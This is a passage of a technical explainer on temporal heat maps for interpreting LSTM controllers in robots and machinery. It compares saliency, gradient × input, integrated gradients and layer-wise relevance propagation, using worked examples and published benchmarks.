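# Heat maps over time as post hoc explanations of LSTM controllers

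## LSTM controllers and heat maps over time

A long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a neural network that processes a sequence one step at a time and carries a set of stored numbers from each step to the next. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the design in 1997, and for years it was the leading technique in speech and language processing. Engineers also use LSTMs to control machines such as humanoid robots and construction equipment. An LSTM controller chooses each action from its current measurements and the stored numbers, so the reason for an action may be a measurement from many steps earlier. Analysts can search for that reason with a temporal heat map, a coloured grid with time along one axis and either the network's inputs or the components of its memory along the other. They draw these grids after training and do not change the network.

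### Why a controller needs memory

A controller receives measurements of a system, outputs an action, and repeats this a hundred times a second or once a day, depending on the system. This forms a closed loop because each action changes the system that produces the next measurements. In reinforcement learning, where a network learns from a numerical reward which actions work well, the rule that turns measurements into actions is called a policy.

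A controller can manage without memory if the current measurements determine what to do, but often they do not. A task is partially observable when the measurements leave out something relevant about the system's true state. Hausknecht and Stone (2015), in *Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs*, give the example of the video game Pong, where a single frame shows the positions of the ball and paddles but not the ball's velocity. A player who does not know the ball's direction cannot place the paddle. The difficulty is greater for a walking robot without cameras. *SleepWalking* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the robot's joint angles just before a foot lands can be much the same on flat ground, at the edge of a stair and over an irregular foothold, although the three situations call for different movements.

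One remedy is to give the controller a window of recent measurements. Hausknecht and Stone started from an Atari-playing network that took the last four screens as input, and they could not find a game among its 49 that was still partially observable with four screens. But a window fails when the relevant measurement is too old to be in it. *Reinforcement Learning with Long Short Term Memory* (Bakker, 2001) tests this case. An agent starts at one end of a corridor, where a sign indicates whether the goal is north or south. It then walks down the corridor, where every position looks the same, to a T-junction, where it has to turn the right way with nothing there to indicate which way that is. Bakker's LSTM network, with only three memory cells, learned the task in all ten training runs for corridors of up to 50 steps, and the success rate fell gradually beyond that. An older kind of recurrent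 network began to fail at shorter lengths.

Ideally, a controller's memory would hold the probability of each possible state of the system, given everything observed and done so far. Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* that this distribution, usually called the *belief*, is all the controller needs from the history to choose the best action. On the standard reading, which *Hidden States as Value Gradients* (2026) summarises, a recurrent controller's memory approximates the belief. A belief combines many measurements and need not preserve any one of them, so the question of which past input an action depended on may have no short answer.

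How much a controller benefits from memory depends on how much of the system is hidden from it. Kiram, Youkana and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chemotherapy Control under Partial Observability*, trained controllers to dose chemotherapy in a simulated patient. When every variable was visible, an LSTM controller reached an average score of 388.8, and a memoryless controller trained with the same basic algorithm reached 367.7. The researchers then hid the number of healthy cells and added noise to both the remaining measurements and the patient's simulated physiology. The LSTM controller still scored 380.4, while the memoryless one dropped to −49.8, with a standard deviation of 252 across ten training runs. Because the researchers made these changes together, we can't tell how much of the drop came from the hidden variable and how much from the noise. The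 small gap under full visibility also means that an LSTM controller's actions may not depend much on the past.

### The LSTM cell

Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, write the common form of the network as six equations. With $h$ for the hidden state and tanh as the squashing function for content, they read:

$$
\begin{aligned}
z_t &= \tanh(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1} + b_z) && \text{candidate}\\
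i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i) && \text{input gate}\\
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f) && \text{forget gate}\\
c_t &= i_t \odot z_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1} && \text{cell state}\\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o) && \text{output gate}\\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t) && \text{hidden state}
\end{aligned}
$$

$x_t$ is the vector of measurements at step $t$. The matrices $W$ and $U$ and the vectors $b$ hold the weights learned in training. The sigmoid $\sigma$ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, tanh to one between −1 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors component by component. Each component of the state vectors is a unit, so an LSTM with 128 units has 128 cell values and 128 values for each gate.

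The candidate $z_t$ is new content that could be added to the cell. The input gate sets the fraction of it that is added, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The forget gate sets the fraction of the old cell value that is kept, so a value near 0 erases nearly all of the memory. (The 1997 design lacked this gate, and Bakker still called it a recent addition four years later.) The output gate sets how much of the cell's content passes into the hidden state, which goes to the action layer and back into the LSTM at the next step. Content can therefore stay in the cell for a long time without affecting any action if the output gate is closed.

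The fourth equation is the heart of the design. It updates the memory by addition, which slows the fading of the training signal on its way back through time. Substituting the equation into itself, for a cell that starts empty, gives

$$c_t = \sum_{k=1}^{t} \Big(\prod_{j=k+1}^{t} f_j\Big) \odot i_k \odot z_k .$$

The cell is a sum of past writes, each shrunk by every later forget gate. The step with the largest surviving write is not necessarily the one that mattered most, because the gates and the candidate also depend on $h_{t-1}$, and through it on earlier inputs. A measurement at step 3 can matter because it put something into the cell, or because it changed a gate at step 4 and so let something else in. Arras and colleagues recall that the gates were originally designed to regulate the flow of information, not to be information. Anyone designing an explanation method has to choose whether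 to give the gates no credit for that reason, and the choice greatly affects the resulting heat map.

### Where recurrent controllers run today

The best-known step after Bakker's mazes came from Hausknecht and Stone, who replaced one layer of the Atari network with an LSTM and fed it one screen at a time. It learned to play a version of Pong in which each screen had a 50% chance of being blank. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026), a survey, traces the development from this work to recurrent versions of the main algorithms for continuous control. Kiram and colleagues used one of these for their dosing problem.

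LSTM controllers now run on heavy and expensive machines. The humanoid robot Digit balances, walks and lifts under an LSTM with fewer than a million parameters, according to Agility Robotics' *Training a Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* (August 2025). The company trained the network entirely in simulation and put it on the robot without further training. *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader* (Roullier, Chevet and colleagues, November 2026) describes an LSTM that controls the speed of a 23.2-ton loader. The loader has only a GPS receiver, a steering-angle sensor and an inertial sensor, so nothing measures the engaged gear or the hydraulic pressures. The controller has two layers of 128 units each and runs at 100 steps a second, and its internal state serves as a record of the machine's recent behaviour. A second, larger LSTM imitates the loader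 and served as the training simulator. Only a heat map of the smaller LSTM would explain an action, because the larger one makes predictions about the machine.

Pan and colleagues' robot also has an LSTM, with a single layer of 256 units. *Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware* (2026) reports an LSTM gait controller on a small four-legged robot, the Mini Pupper 2, but the network ran open-loop, producing the gait without using feedback from the real joints.

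A paper with "recurrent" in its title does not necessarily use an LSTM. Linear recurrent networks train faster because the computer can process many time steps in parallel. They have done very well on partially observable tasks, and Zhao and colleagues set out to explain why. The humanoid in *Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates* (2026), which learned to dribble a ball into a goal, uses a recurrent state-space model. The paper compares this model with a GRU, a gated cell simpler than the LSTM. *DRAM* (Zhao, Shan and colleagues, 2026) uses a matrix-shaped memory with a different update rule for robot manipulation. Any technique that relies on the LSTM's particular gates needs reworking before it applies to these networks.

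### Explanation after training

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025), which covers more than 250 papers, distinguishes intrinsic from post hoc explanations, and global from local ones. An explanation is intrinsic when people can read the policy itself, such as a short set of rules. It is post hoc when it is produced after the learning phase, without changing the policy. A global explanation describes the whole policy, while a local one concerns the choice of one action. Temporal heat maps of inputs are post hoc and local.

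The numbers behind such a map are attributions, or scores for how much one input at one time step contributed to one output. *AnchorMoE* (2026), a paper on classifying time series, sorts most of the methods for computing them into two families. Gradient methods work backwards from the output through the network's equations. Perturbation methods change an input and record how the output changes. Arras and colleagues' technique also works backwards, but it passes shares of the output back from layer to layer. Because all these methods are post hoc, the explanation is separate from the calculation it explains, so a map can look sensible and still be wrong about the network. Agreement between the map and the network's calculation is called faithfulness, and it has to be tested separately.

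Some networks use attention weights to set how much each part of their input counts as they run. These weights are part of the calculation that produces the action, so they are not post hoc. In *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* (Tang, Nguyen and Ha, 2020), for example, the controller receives only the image patches with the highest attention scores.

Gradient methods applied to a time series score every combination of time step and variable, and *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) notes that they score each one independently. Two bright squares on the resulting heat map may mark inputs that each contributed half of the effect or inputs that had an effect only in combination, and the colours are the same in both cases.

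### Two grids, and one map for each action

The term "temporal heat map" covers two kinds of picture. In the first, the rows are input features and each square's colour is an attribution, such as how much the steering angle at step 40 contributed to the action at step 90. In the second, the rows are memory units and, in the plain form, the colour is the recorded value of a unit's cell state or hidden state at that step. This kind doesn't require choosing an action first, so one grid covers the whole episode. However, it doesn't show whether a stored value affected an action, since a closed output gate may have blocked it. It can also miss some of what reaches the action layer, as in Kiram and colleagues' dosing controller, where the current measurements have a direct path to the action that bypasses the LSTM.

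An input map explains one action at one moment. In *Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction*, Leung, Rooke and colleagues (2021) write $I(S, a, b)$ for the importance of a set of features $S$ at time $a$ to the prediction at time $b$. Their networks were GRUs that made predictions, but the notation also works for a controller if $b$ is the time of the action. A flat grid has room for only one of the two times, so each grid holds $b$ fixed, and an episode of a thousand actions needs a thousand grids.

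The loader's speed controller receives four numbers at each step: the speed error, the steering angle, the rate at which that angle changes, and the size of its last change of action. It outputs 1,000 actions in ten seconds of driving. The map for the last action has four rows and 1,000 columns, and the maps for all 1,000 actions together hold about two million scores. A single recording covers the cell state over the same ten seconds, with 256 rows, one for each unit in the two layers.

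If neighbouring maps were nearly alike, a few could stand for the rest. Yadav and Subbian (2025), in *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, examined this in a network that predicts circulatory failure in intensive care every five minutes from 231 clinical features. For each of two patients already in failure, they compared the maps for two consecutive steps and found that these differed considerably under the gradient and perturbation methods they tested. They also found no clear rule for merging the maps, whether by averaging or by a rolling window. The comparison covered only two patients, and the network was a transformer, not an LSTM. Differences between neighbouring maps are also not necessarily errors of the method. A patient's condition seldom changes much in five minutes, but the right action for a controller may be quite different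 from one step to the next.

Leung and colleagues average $I(S, a, b)$ over a stretch of later times $b$, which yields a single grid but loses the information about which prediction each input mattered for. *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes* (2026) uses a different kind of averaging for an LSTM that classifies faults and is not a controller. Its heat map shows the mean contribution of each feature over a number of input sequences, drawn from the first 100 samples after a disturbance. This is a reasonable summary of which sensors matter for a diagnosis, but it doesn't show when they mattered for any single output.

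A third grid looks like an input map, but each of its columns explains a different action. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) computes attributions for a compressed-air controller at every time step and plots them along the control sequence, so each column explains the action taken at that step. This controller has no memory, so the plot leaves nothing out. The same plot for an LSTM controller would contain only the scores with $a = b$ in Leung and colleagues' notation, and would omit every influence of the past. A bright square at minute three would mean that the pressure reading mattered to the action at minute three. In an input map for an action at minute ten, the same square would mean that the old reading still mattered seven minutes later. Because the two plots look alike, readers need the caption to distinguish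 them.

### A cue and a trigger

A constructed example small enough to work by hand makes it possible to compare the methods. It is a relative of Bakker's corridor, with one unit and two inputs. The first input, the cue, has the value 1 at step 1 and 0 afterwards. The second, the trigger, has the value 1 at step 20 and 0 before. The equations are

$$c_t = \text{cue}_t + 0.95\,c_{t-1}, \qquad o_t = \sigma(-3.89 + 7.78 \times \text{trigger}_t), \qquad \text{action}_t = o_t \tanh(c_t).$$

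This LSTM is heavily constrained. The cue enters the cell linearly and at full strength, the forget gate stays at 0.95, and the hidden state, which here is the action, does not feed back into the gates. The trigger affects only the output gate, which it raises from 0.02 to 0.98.

| Step | Cue | Trigger | Cell state | Output gate | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.02 | 0.015 |
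| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.950 | 0.02 | 0.015 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.630 | 0.02 | 0.011 |
| 19 | 0 | 0 | 0.397 | 0.02 | 0.008 |
| 20 | 0 | 1 | 0.377 | 0.98 | 0.353 |

By step 20, the forget gate has scaled the cell's value nineteen times since the cue, leaving $0.95^{19} = 0.377$. The action is $0.98 \times \tanh(0.377) = 0.353$. The recording of the memory is a single row that starts bright and fades evenly, with no mark at the step where the behaviour changes. The input map for the action at step 20 has two rows and twenty columns, and only two of its forty squares correspond to nonzero inputs.

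Everything in the cell came from the cue. But the action, which had shrunk at each of steps 2 to 19, grew more than fortyfold at the step when the trigger arrived. Which of the two inputs caused the action, and how bright should each one's square be on the heat map?

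## Gradient heat maps and the fading of early inputs

A gradient heat map can set the brightness of the cue's and the trigger's squares by how much the action would change if either input changed slightly. This rate of change is the gradient of the action with respect to the input. The software that trains neural networks already computes gradients, so a single backward pass from one action gives a score for every square of its heat map. There are several ways to turn the gradient into a score, and the cue's and the trigger's scores depend on which one is used.

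### Saliency, gradient × input and integrated gradients

Let $a_T$ be the action at step $T$, a single number such as a motor torque, and let $x_{k,d}$ be input feature $d$ at step $k$. Saliency is the size of the gradient:

$$S_{k,d} = \left|\frac{\partial a_T}{\partial x_{k,d}}\right|$$

Some papers call any heat map of this kind a saliency map, whichever method produced it. For the action at step 20, the cue at step 1 has a saliency of 0.32 and the trigger has 0.055, so the cue seems nearly six times as important. The trigger's score is low because the output gate is saturated at 0.98, where the sigmoid is almost flat, so a small change in the trigger hardly affects the gate. Without any trigger, however, the gate would stay closed and the action would be 0.007 instead of 0.353. The gradient misses this because it describes only the effect of small changes to the actual input, and removing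 the trigger is a large change.

The brightest square in the cue's row is at step 20, with a score of 0.85, although there was no cue at that step. Saliency measures how sensitive the action is to an input, whether or not anything happened in that input. A cue arriving at step 20 would have had a large effect, because the forget gate would not yet have shrunk it.

Gradient × input removes this effect by multiplying each gradient by the input's value:

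$$G_{k,d} = x_{k,d}\,\frac{\partial a_T}{\partial x_{k,d}}$$

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) compares gradient × input to the way people read a linear model, by multiplying each coefficient by the value of its feature. In the example, gradient × input blanks the 38 squares with zero input and leaves the other two at 0.32 and 0.055. It also makes rows with different units comparable. The saliency of a distance in millimetres is a thousandth of that of the same distance in metres, while gradient × input is the same for both. But an input of zero always scores zero, even though it can be decisive for a controller, as when a speed error of zero means that the machine has reached its target speed.

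Neither method solves the problem of the saturated gate. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate it with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input has plainly raised the output. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input $x'$ that stands for the absence of a signal, moves in a straight line to the actual input $x$, and averages the gradient along the way:

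$$\mathrm{IG}_{k,d} = (x_{k,d}-x'_{k,d})\int_0^1 \frac{\partial a_T\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_{k,d}}\,d\alpha$$

In practice this takes between 20 and 300 gradient calculations. The scores always add up to the difference between the action at $x$ and the action at $x'$, a property called completeness. *Time series saliency maps* (2025) derives completeness from Stokes' theorem, which says that the total depends only on the two ends of the path, although the path between them affects how the total is divided among the inputs.

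With a baseline of zeros, the cue and the trigger grow together along the path. Halfway along, the output gate is in the steep part of its range, so the trigger gets a large gradient there. The cue receives about 0.175 and the trigger about 0.178, which add up to the action of 0.353.

The equal split comes from the choice of baseline, even though it looks sensible for two inputs that were both necessary. If the baseline already contains the trigger and lacks only the cue, the cue gets all the credit, and in the reverse case the trigger does.

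| Method | Cue, step 1 | Trigger, step 20 | Cue input, step 20 (no cue present) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | 0.32 | 0.055 | 0.85 |
| Gradient × input | 0.32 | 0.055 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline of zeros | 0.175 | 0.178 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline with trigger only | 0.353 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline with cue only | 0 | 0.346 | 0 |

Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to choose a baseline at which the output is near zero. All three baselines in the table meet that condition, so the advice does not determine which one to use. Depending on the baseline, the heat map explains why the controller acted as it did rather than as it would have with no inputs, with no cue, or with no trigger. A heat map of integrated gradients is hard to interpret if its caption does not give the baseline.

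When a signal repeats, the baseline also has to be in phase with it. *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (2026) describes this problem for heartbeats. A walking robot's joint angles also repeat, so a baseline stride half a cycle out of phase would make ordinary leg movement look important.

### How the gradient fades

The cue's gradient contains the factor $0.95^{19}$, by which the forget gate had shrunk the cue. To see where such factors come from in a full LSTM, it is necessary to follow both of its state vectors, since $c_{t-1}$ and $h_{t-1}$ each affect the next step. A small change in the two vectors passes to the next step as

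$$
\begin{pmatrix} dc_t \\ dh_t \end{pmatrix}
=
\begin{pmatrix} F_t & A_t \\ D_tF_t & D_tA_t+B_t \end{pmatrix}
\begin{pmatrix} dc_{t-1} \\ dh_{t-1} \end{pmatrix}.
$$

$F_t$ is a diagonal matrix of the forget-gate values $f_t$. $D_t$ is a diagonal matrix with entries $o_t(1-\tanh^2 c_t)$, the rate at which the cell state passes into the hidden state. The other two matrices describe the routes through the gates and the candidate:

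$$
\begin{aligned}
A_t &= \mathrm{diag}\big(c_{t-1}f_t(1-f_t)\big)U_f + \mathrm{diag}\big(z_t i_t(1-i_t)\big)U_i + \mathrm{diag}\big(i_t(1-z_t^2)\big)U_z\\
B_t &= \mathrm{diag}\big(\tanh(c_t)\,o_t(1-o_t)\big)U_o
\end{aligned}
$$

The full gradient multiplies one of these block matrices for every step between $k$ and $T$. Expanding the product gives a sum over all the routes by which the old input can reach the action. On one of them, the influence enters the cell at step $k$ and stays there until the end:

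$$
\frac{\partial a_T}{\partial h_T}\; D_T \left(\prod_{j=k+1}^{T} F_j\right) \frac{\partial c_k}{\partial x_k}
$$

Along this direct path, the gradient shrinks by the product of the forget gates. The output-gate factor $D_T$ appears once, when the memory is read. With forget gates at 0.99, a hundred steps leave $0.99^{100} = 0.37$ of the gradient. At 0.9 they leave 0.00003, which looks like zero on an ordinary colour scale. The gradient halves about every 69 steps at 0.99 and about every 7 steps at 0.9. For a controller that acts 100 times a second, these half-lives are about 0.7 seconds and 0.07 seconds.

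The same product multiplies the old content, as the expanded equation for the cell state showed. When the forget gates have nearly erased a measurement from the cell, a dark square correctly indicates that little of it is left on this path. The other paths, through $A_t$ and $B_t$, can strengthen the gradient or partly cancel it. The worked example has no other paths, so the direct path gives its exact gradient: $0.98 \times 0.87 \times 0.377 = 0.32$.

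Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2019), in *Input-Cell Attention Reduces Vanishing Saliency of Recurrent Neural Networks*, also correctly traced the fading to the forget gate, but they overstated its speed because they followed only the hidden state from step to step. They dropped the terms containing weight matrices, which vanish over many steps if the matrices' largest eigenvalue is below 1, and kept a factor of $o_t(1-\tanh^2 c_t)f_t$ for every step. This counts the output gate at every step instead of once. With forget gates at 0.99, output gates at 0.5 and small cell values, their formula leaves about $3 \times 10^{-31}$ after a hundred steps, while the direct path leaves 0.18. The error is largest when an LSTM stores information for later use while its output gate is closed. In the cue example, their formula gives less than $10^{-30}$ for a gradient of 0.32.

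### Early, middle and late blocks

Ismail and colleagues then tested how LSTM heat maps behave. They generated random-noise series with 100 steps and 100 features, then added 1 to a block of features in one class and subtracted 1 in the other. The network had to tell the two classes apart after the last step. The block lay in the first 30 steps in one dataset, between steps 30 and 70 in another, and in the last 30 steps in a third. Since everything outside the block was noise, a good map should be bright inside it. The table gives the overlap score for the saliency maps, with the network's accuracy in brackets.

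| Network | Early block | Middle block | Late block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LSTM | 0.000 (53.4%) | 0.000 (98.6%) | 0.019 (100%) |
| LSTM with max pooling | 0.002 (99.9%) | 0.001 (100%) | 0.002 (100%) |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 0.103 (100%) | 0.124 (100%) | 0.110 (100%) |

The early-block result for the plain LSTM is weak evidence that the heat map is misleading. The network was correct 53.4% of the time, and guessing between two classes gives 50%, so it had hardly learned to use the block and a map that shows nothing there may be right. The middle-block result is much stronger evidence, because the network was correct 98.6% of the time, which it could only achieve by using the block, yet the overlap was still 0.000.

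Forgetting may not have been the cause, because the network kept enough of the middle block to classify almost every series correctly. Saturation could also explain the result. Forty steps of consistent evidence could push the cell into the flat part of the tanh, where the gradient nearly disappears for the same reason as the trigger's. The experiment used only saliency, so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

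The row for max pooling supports the same conclusion. This network takes the maximum of each hidden unit over all time steps, which can give an early input a short route to the output. It classified the early block with 99.9% accuracy, and its maps scored as badly on the late block as on the early one. Forgetting can't explain the low score on the late block, because the network had only just received those inputs.

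Part of the trouble lies in the overlap score. With $R_i$ for the saliency of square $i$, it is

$$J = \frac{\sum_i \min(|x_i|, R_i)}{\sum_i \max(|x_i|, R_i)}.$$

The formula compares the map with the magnitude of the input at all 10,000 squares, including the noise. If the gradients are small everywhere, the score is close to zero no matter where the brightest squares are, and multiplying the whole map by ten would raise the score without changing the picture. The researchers also measured the distance between each map and an ideal one, on a scale where a blank map scores exactly 1. The plain LSTM scored 1.006, 1.003 and 0.985 on the three blocks. The numbers therefore show that its gradients were tiny, but are much weaker evidence of where the largest ones were.

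A second experiment avoids this problem. Ismail and colleagues trained networks to identify which task a person had done in a brain scanner, using recordings of the task and the rest period that followed. Networks trained on the rest periods alone did no better than chance, yet more than 70% of the plain LSTM's top-scoring inputs came from the rest period. Removing the top tenth of inputs on the LSTM's own map lowered its accuracy by 2 percentage points. Removing the inputs ranked highest on the map of a network with input-cell attention lowered it by 6, so the LSTM's own map was the poorer guide to what it relied on. A high gradient in the rest period could still be correct, because gradients measure sensitivity rather than reliance, and a disturbance just before the output may well have had a large effect on it.

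The paper proposes input-cell attention as a remedy. At each step, the LSTM cell receives a mixture of all the inputs so far, with learned weights, instead of only the current input. The gradient can then go from the last step to any earlier input without passing through the chain of forget gates. The maps improved for all three blocks, although their distance from the ideal was still around 0.9.

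However, this is a different network that has to be trained from scratch, so its heat map can't explain the decisions of an LSTM that is already running a machine. It also takes the whole history as input, and LSTM controllers are used largely to avoid storing that history.

Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, kept the architecture but changed the training, so this remedy, too, produces a network with new weights. They replaced the inputs that had the smallest gradients with random values and penalised the network if its output changed. They then repeated the test with early, middle and late blocks, this time measuring precision (how much of the brightness falls on informative squares) and recall (how many of those squares are bright). The ordinary LSTM's maps scored better the later the block came, and guided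 training removed this bias. But on a broader set of ten datasets, the precision of the LSTM's maps stayed below that of random scores, even with guided training and integrated gradients.

### Does an LSTM give early inputs equal credit?

Arras and colleagues seem to contradict this. They say the LSTM has "uniform credit assignment", meaning that the first word of a sentence can count as much as the last. They are describing the error signal during training, which travels back along the same route as the gradient in a heat map.

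Their claim holds only if the forget gate is at or close to one. Later in the same chapter, they derive the product of forget gates for their own technique, which passes shares of the output backwards. They conclude that only the few most recent steps receive any credit unless the gate equals one.

The two groups agree on the mechanism but assume different forget gate values. The 1997 design had no forget gate, which is equivalent to fixing it at one, so it always gave equal credit along the direct path. In a modern LSTM, the credit depends on the gate values learned in training. With a forget gate of 0.999, about 90% of the gradient remains after a hundred steps. Even with every forget gate at one, the credit is equal only for the candidates $z_k$, because the input gate determines how much of each candidate enters the cell.

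A test by Arras and colleagues fits this account. They trained fifty LSTMs with a single memory cell to add two marked numbers in a sequence, and fifty more to subtract them. The networks were almost exact on sequences of 13 and 14 steps, so they could hardly have lost the first number before the second arrived. Gradient × input put 99.7% of the total score on the two relevant positions for addition and 98.3% for subtraction. The plain gradient did so badly that Arras and colleagues left it out of the results. When a task requires the network to keep an early input intact, a gradient × input map can identify that input, at least over 14 steps.

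An engineer can check whether a controller has forgotten an early input by recording the forget gates during an episode and multiplying their values from that step to the present, separately for each unit. If the product is near zero in every unit, the direct path carries almost nothing from that step, which explains a dark column on the map, although information may still have survived by moving between units through the gates. If the product is near one and the column is still dark, saturation is a likelier cause than forgetting. Integrated gradients were designed for saturation and may help in that case, but they do not undo forgetting, because every gradient along the integration path also passes through the forget gates.

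Dark early columns also occur in networks that have no forget gates. Yadav and Subbian found that gradient methods applied to their intensive-care transformer gave the highest scores to the current time step and scores near zero to earlier ones. They consider this a failure because clinicians want to see the warning signs that preceded a crisis. But the heat maps could also be accurate, if the network relies mostly on the latest readings.

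*A Systematic Benchmark of Explainable Methods for Temporal Attribution* (2026) supports the second reading, though for recommenders that work from a sequence of a user's earlier choices. It finds that gradient methods are reliable and that their patterns over time reflect the structure of the task, not a built-in preference for recent items.

*Dual Spatial-Temporal Attribution* (2026) goes further and treats the fading as useful information. It explains a GRU-based detector of suspicious network connections by scoring each past moment by the size of the gradient with respect to the hidden state at that moment. History that the GRU's gates have suppressed therefore gets a low score. The scores are then scaled to add up to one. This makes the most influential moment easy to find but hides whether the past had much influence at all, because one past moment will be the brightest even if every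 old gradient is tiny.

### The right time and the wrong feature

The rows of a heat map are less trustworthy than its columns. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) built 70 synthetic datasets of 50 steps and 50 features, in which they knew which squares were informative. They compared gradient and perturbation methods on LSTMs, convolutional networks and transformers, and reported results only for networks that classified more than 95% of the series correctly. That threshold rules out the doubt that applied to the early block in the 2019 experiment.

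The methods tended to find the right time steps but highlight nearly every feature in them, informative or not. In a map for the wheeled loader, a reader would be able to trust that something at second three mattered, but not whether it was the steering angle or the speed error. The plain LSTM did worst. Masking the inputs that a map ranked highest reduced its accuracy no faster than masking inputs in random order, whichever method had produced the map.

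The paper leaves the mathematical reason open. For saliency in an LSTM, the derivation above suggests part of it. If a single unit receives its measurements only through the candidate, the gradient for feature $d$ at step $k$ is a factor for that step multiplied by the fixed weight $W_{z,d}$. Every column of the map therefore has the same pattern of features and differs only in brightness. The patterns vary more with many units and active gates, but all the features of one step still share the same route through later steps. This can't be the whole explanation, because convolutional networks showed the same fault in the benchmark.

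Ismail and colleagues proposed a correction called temporal saliency rescaling. It first masks all the features of one time step and scores the step by how much the whole heat map changes. For steps that score above a threshold, it then masks the features one at a time and scores each in the same way. The final score of a square is the step's score multiplied by the feature's score.

With plain gradients on a convolutional network, the rescaling raised a combined measure of precision and recall from 0.331 to 0.399 on one dataset and from 0.225 to 0.335 on another. These improvements are modest, and the method takes a lot of computation because it needs a new heat map for every mask. For ten seconds of the loader's driving, with 1,000 steps, four features and a threshold that keeps a tenth of the steps, explaining one action would take about 1,400 maps. *WinTSR* (2024) is a later version that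 applies the rescaling over a window of past steps.

### Unfamiliar inputs and correlated readings

Recent work has focused on the path between the baseline and the actual input. Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) point out in *TIMING* that with a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients scales every time step by the same factor. The relations between time steps stay the same along the path, so the method can't measure the effect of breaking them. The scaled-down series may also be unlike the training data, and the network's gradients there may mean little.

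Jang and colleagues hold randomly chosen segments of the series at their real values, scale only the rest, and average over many such choices. In the worked example, suppose that when one input is scaled, the other stays at its real value half the time. The cue then scores 0.264, the average of 0.175 and 0.353, and the trigger scores 0.262, the average of 0.178 and 0.346. Both scores now reflect that each input was indispensable when the other was present. But they add up to 0.526, well over the action of 0.353. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives up completeness.

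Jang and colleagues also argue that earlier comparisons were unfair to ordinary integrated gradients. Those comparisons removed all the top-ranked inputs at once, so the effects of inputs that raised the output and inputs that lowered it cancelled out. They instead removed inputs one at a time and added up the changes. On a network that predicts deaths in intensive care, integrated gradients scored 0.342 by this measure, *TIMING* scored 0.366, and three recent methods designed for time series scored between 0.013 and 0.204.

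The measure somewhat favours these methods because the experiments "removed" inputs by setting them to zero, which is also the methods' baseline. In a wider test on the same hospital data, *TIMING* led clearly when removed inputs were replaced with zeros, but only tied with an older gradient method when they were replaced with the average value. The main experiments used a GRU, so they are closer to an LSTM controller than most work on heat maps, but the GRU made predictions and did not control anything.

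*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) raises a more basic objection, which concerns inputs that predict each other. Suppose that a second reading is always $\delta$ times the first, $x_2 = \delta x_1$, and compare two models:

$$f_1 = \beta x_2, \qquad f_3 = \beta x_2 + \gamma(x_2 - \delta x_1).$$

The bracket in $f_3$ is zero on every input that can occur, so the two models give identical outputs on those inputs. The gradient with respect to $x_1$, however, is zero for $f_1$ and $-\gamma\delta$ for $f_3$. Saliency, integrated gradients and two related methods gave the first reading a score of zero under $f_1$ and between 0.20 and 0.25 under $f_3$. The paper counts the nonzero scores as false, because an explanation should depend only on how a model behaves on data that occur.

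This matters for controllers, whose sensors may take a hundred readings a second, each barely different from the last. Training does little to favor one way of combining nearly identical readings over another, so two LSTMs that drive a machine in the same way could have quite different heat maps. Whether the maps are wrong depends on what the engineer wants to know. The model $f_3$ does use $x_1$, and if the first sensor failed and the usual relation broke, the output of $f_3$ would change but that of $f_1$ would not. An engineer investigating a sensor fault therefore needs the score that the paper rejects, though it would distract one who wants to know which past events normally guide the machine.

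## Passing the output back through the gates

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the action's value, such as the 0.353 in the worked example, and divides it among the quantities the network combined to produce it. It then divides each share the same way, back through the layers and time steps, until every share has reached an input or a constant. The share a square of the heat map ends up with is its *relevance*. Dividing a sum this way is easy, but an LSTM's gates multiply, and there is no obvious way to divide a product between its two factors.

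### Dividing a sum

Let $R_k$ be the relevance of unit $k$ and $R_{j\leftarrow k}$ the part of it that goes to unit $j$ in the layer below. LRP requires that

$$\sum_j R_{j\leftarrow k} = R_k, \qquad R_j = \sum_k R_{j\leftarrow k}.$$

Each unit passes on everything it receives, so the total stays the same from layer to layer. Arras and colleagues compare this property, called conservation, to Kirchhoff's law for electric currents, under which as much current leaves a junction as enters it. The calculation takes one forward and one backward pass, while integrated gradients needs dozens.

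If unit $k$ computes a weighted sum $z_k = \sum_j a_j w_{jk}$, the *epsilon rule* divides its relevance in proportion to the terms of the sum:

$$R_{j\leftarrow k} = \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{z_k + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_k)}\,R_k$$

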